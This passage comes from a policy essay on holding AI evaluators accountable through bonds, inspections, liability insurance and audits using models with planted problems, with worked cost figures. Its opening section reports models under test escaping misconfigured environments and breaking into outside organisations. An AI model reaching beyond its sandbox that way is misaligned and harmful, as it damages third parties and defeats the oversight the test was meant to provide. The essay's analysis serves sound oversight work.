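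Another option is to make Irregular pay only if it was careless. A tribunal would then have to decide what a careful tester does, but evaluators have no uniform rules. It would also need the contracts, test settings and network traffic records, which Irregular and its clients hold. Four clients had the same problem, which suggests a fault at Irregular rather than a misunderstanding with one client, but the same misunderstanding could have affected all four contracts.

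Irregular's clients might not help an investigator much. Their records could reveal their own mistakes, and OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with Irregular. The organisations that the models broke into have more reason to press a claim, but they can't see how Irregular ran the tests. An investigator would need the power to demand the records.

The new laws wouldn't necessarily provide that. The Illinois Senate's version makes developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it defines these mostly as death, injury and catastrophic damage. These break-ins probably wouldn't qualify, and the duty doesn't apply to evaluators. California could treat a misconfigured test as a cybersecurity lapse under SB 813, but only if the evaluator had chosen to become a designated organisation.

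A narrower trigger would be easier to enforce. The evaluator would have to confirm before each test that the model couldn't reach the outside world, record the check, and have someone watch for unexpected connections. It would forfeit money if an inspector found it had skipped any of these steps, even if nothing had gone wrong.

That bond could be quite small. Suppose these precautions cost $20,000 per test, a firm that skips them has a 10 per cent chance of losing its stake, and a careful firm has a 2 per cent chance of losing it by mistake. The stake has to be at least

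$20,000 / (0.10 − 0.02) = $250,000

If inspectors visited a quarter of tests without warning and always judged them correctly, $80,000 would be enough. A company with 45 employees could probably afford either amount, but it would have to forfeit the amount separately for each test where it skipped the precautions.

The stake can be small because the evaluator saves little by being careless. A small stake wouldn't compensate an organisation that lost millions of dollars in a break-in, so the evaluator would also need liability insurance.

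A bond might not have prevented these incidents. If Irregular's staff were sure the environment was closed, the threat of losing money after an escape might not have made them look again. A penalty for skipping the check could have. But if they checked and misunderstood what they saw, even that penalty wouldn't have helped.

### When a test misses a dangerous ability

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model can't give an amateur useful help with a weapon, and eight months later someone shows that it can. The evaluator may have invented its results, skipped tests it had promised to run, or worked carefully and still missed the problem.

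Making evaluators forfeit a bond for every problem they miss would punish many careful ones. After the test, users can discover new ways of questioning the model or connect it to other software, and the developer can change it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that auditors state the conditions under which it holds. The bond's terms could then make an evaluator forfeit money only if its claim was false under those conditions. But a large bond would encourage the evaluator to add so many conditions that its claim covered almost nothing.

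To prove carelessness, a second evaluator would have to repeat the work on the same version of the model. The Illinois Senate's version of the bill requires the developer to keep the unredacted report while it offers the model and for five years afterwards, but the audit rules don't require it to keep the model. The second evaluator would also know what to look for, and a danger that is easy to find once described may have been very hard to find before.

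The stake would have to be $30 million to deter a deliberate false pass, using the figures in the earlier worked example. An evaluator can't easily reduce this amount by being more careful, because the amount depends on how well others can check the evaluator's work.

Regulators could test evaluators by sending them a mixture of ordinary models and models with planted problems, without saying which were which. This form of backcheck could identify careless evaluators before an accident happens.

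For example, suppose a regulator sends an evaluator ten models with planted problems over a year. A careful evaluator finds each problem nine times out of ten, and a careless one finds it half the time. The evaluator would gain $3 million a year by doing careless work. The stake that makes this unprofitable depends on how many misses the regulator allows:

| Evaluator forfeits its stake if it misses | Chance for a careful evaluator | Chance for a careless evaluator | Stake needed | Careful evaluator's expected loss |
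|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more of 10 | 7.0% | 94.5% | $3.4 million | $241,000 a year |
| 4 or more of 10 | 1.3% | 82.8% | $3.7 million | $47,000 a year |

Allowing one more miss barely raises the necessary stake, but it cuts the careful evaluator's expected loss by about four-fifths. Each stake is about an eighth of the $30 million in the earlier example. These figures assume that the tests are independent. A careful evaluator whose methods can't find one kind of planted problem might miss several of that kind and lose its stake unfairly.

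Planted problems would have other drawbacks. If the regulator planted a dangerous ability, someone might steal or misuse the model. A harmless secret would be safer, but an evaluator good at finding harmless secrets might not be as good at finding weapons knowledge. Evaluators could also guess which models were real, perhaps because they had heard that a developer had just finished one. Building the test models would cost money, though altering an existing model would be much cheaper than training a new one.

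This method also can't catch an evaluator that does careful work for everyone except one developer that bribes it, because that developer would tell the evaluator which model to expect from it. To catch this, someone would have to repeat the evaluation of the real model.

### When nobody can collect

An idea from internet forums is for evaluators to work somewhat like insurers. A developer would pay an evaluator a fee, and the evaluator would pay the developer a much larger sum if it missed something. That sum would have to be smaller than the developer's loss from the failure. If a miss cost the developer $50 million and the evaluator paid it $80 million, the developer would gain $30 million and might hide the problem from the evaluator. Having the evaluator pay into a public fund instead would avoid this.

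The person who proposed the scheme admitted that it does nothing about risks to humanity's survival, because no one would be left to collect. A bond has the same problem. If a false report contributed to human extinction, the evaluator would never forfeit the money, so doubling the bond would not add any deterrent. The evaluator's staff would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful with or without a bond.

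Even a disaster that doesn't kill everyone could cause losses far larger than any bond. The Illinois Senate's version defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. A $30 million bond would cover 3 per cent of a $1 billion loss, and most evaluators would lack the assets to pay the rest.

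As in the Brumadinho example, a small bond that an evaluator loses when inspectors find skipped tests could deter more than a large one forfeited only after a rare disaster. But inspectors can check only for tests that someone has thought to require, so an evaluator could pass every inspection and keep its bond while approving a model with a danger that nobody had considered.
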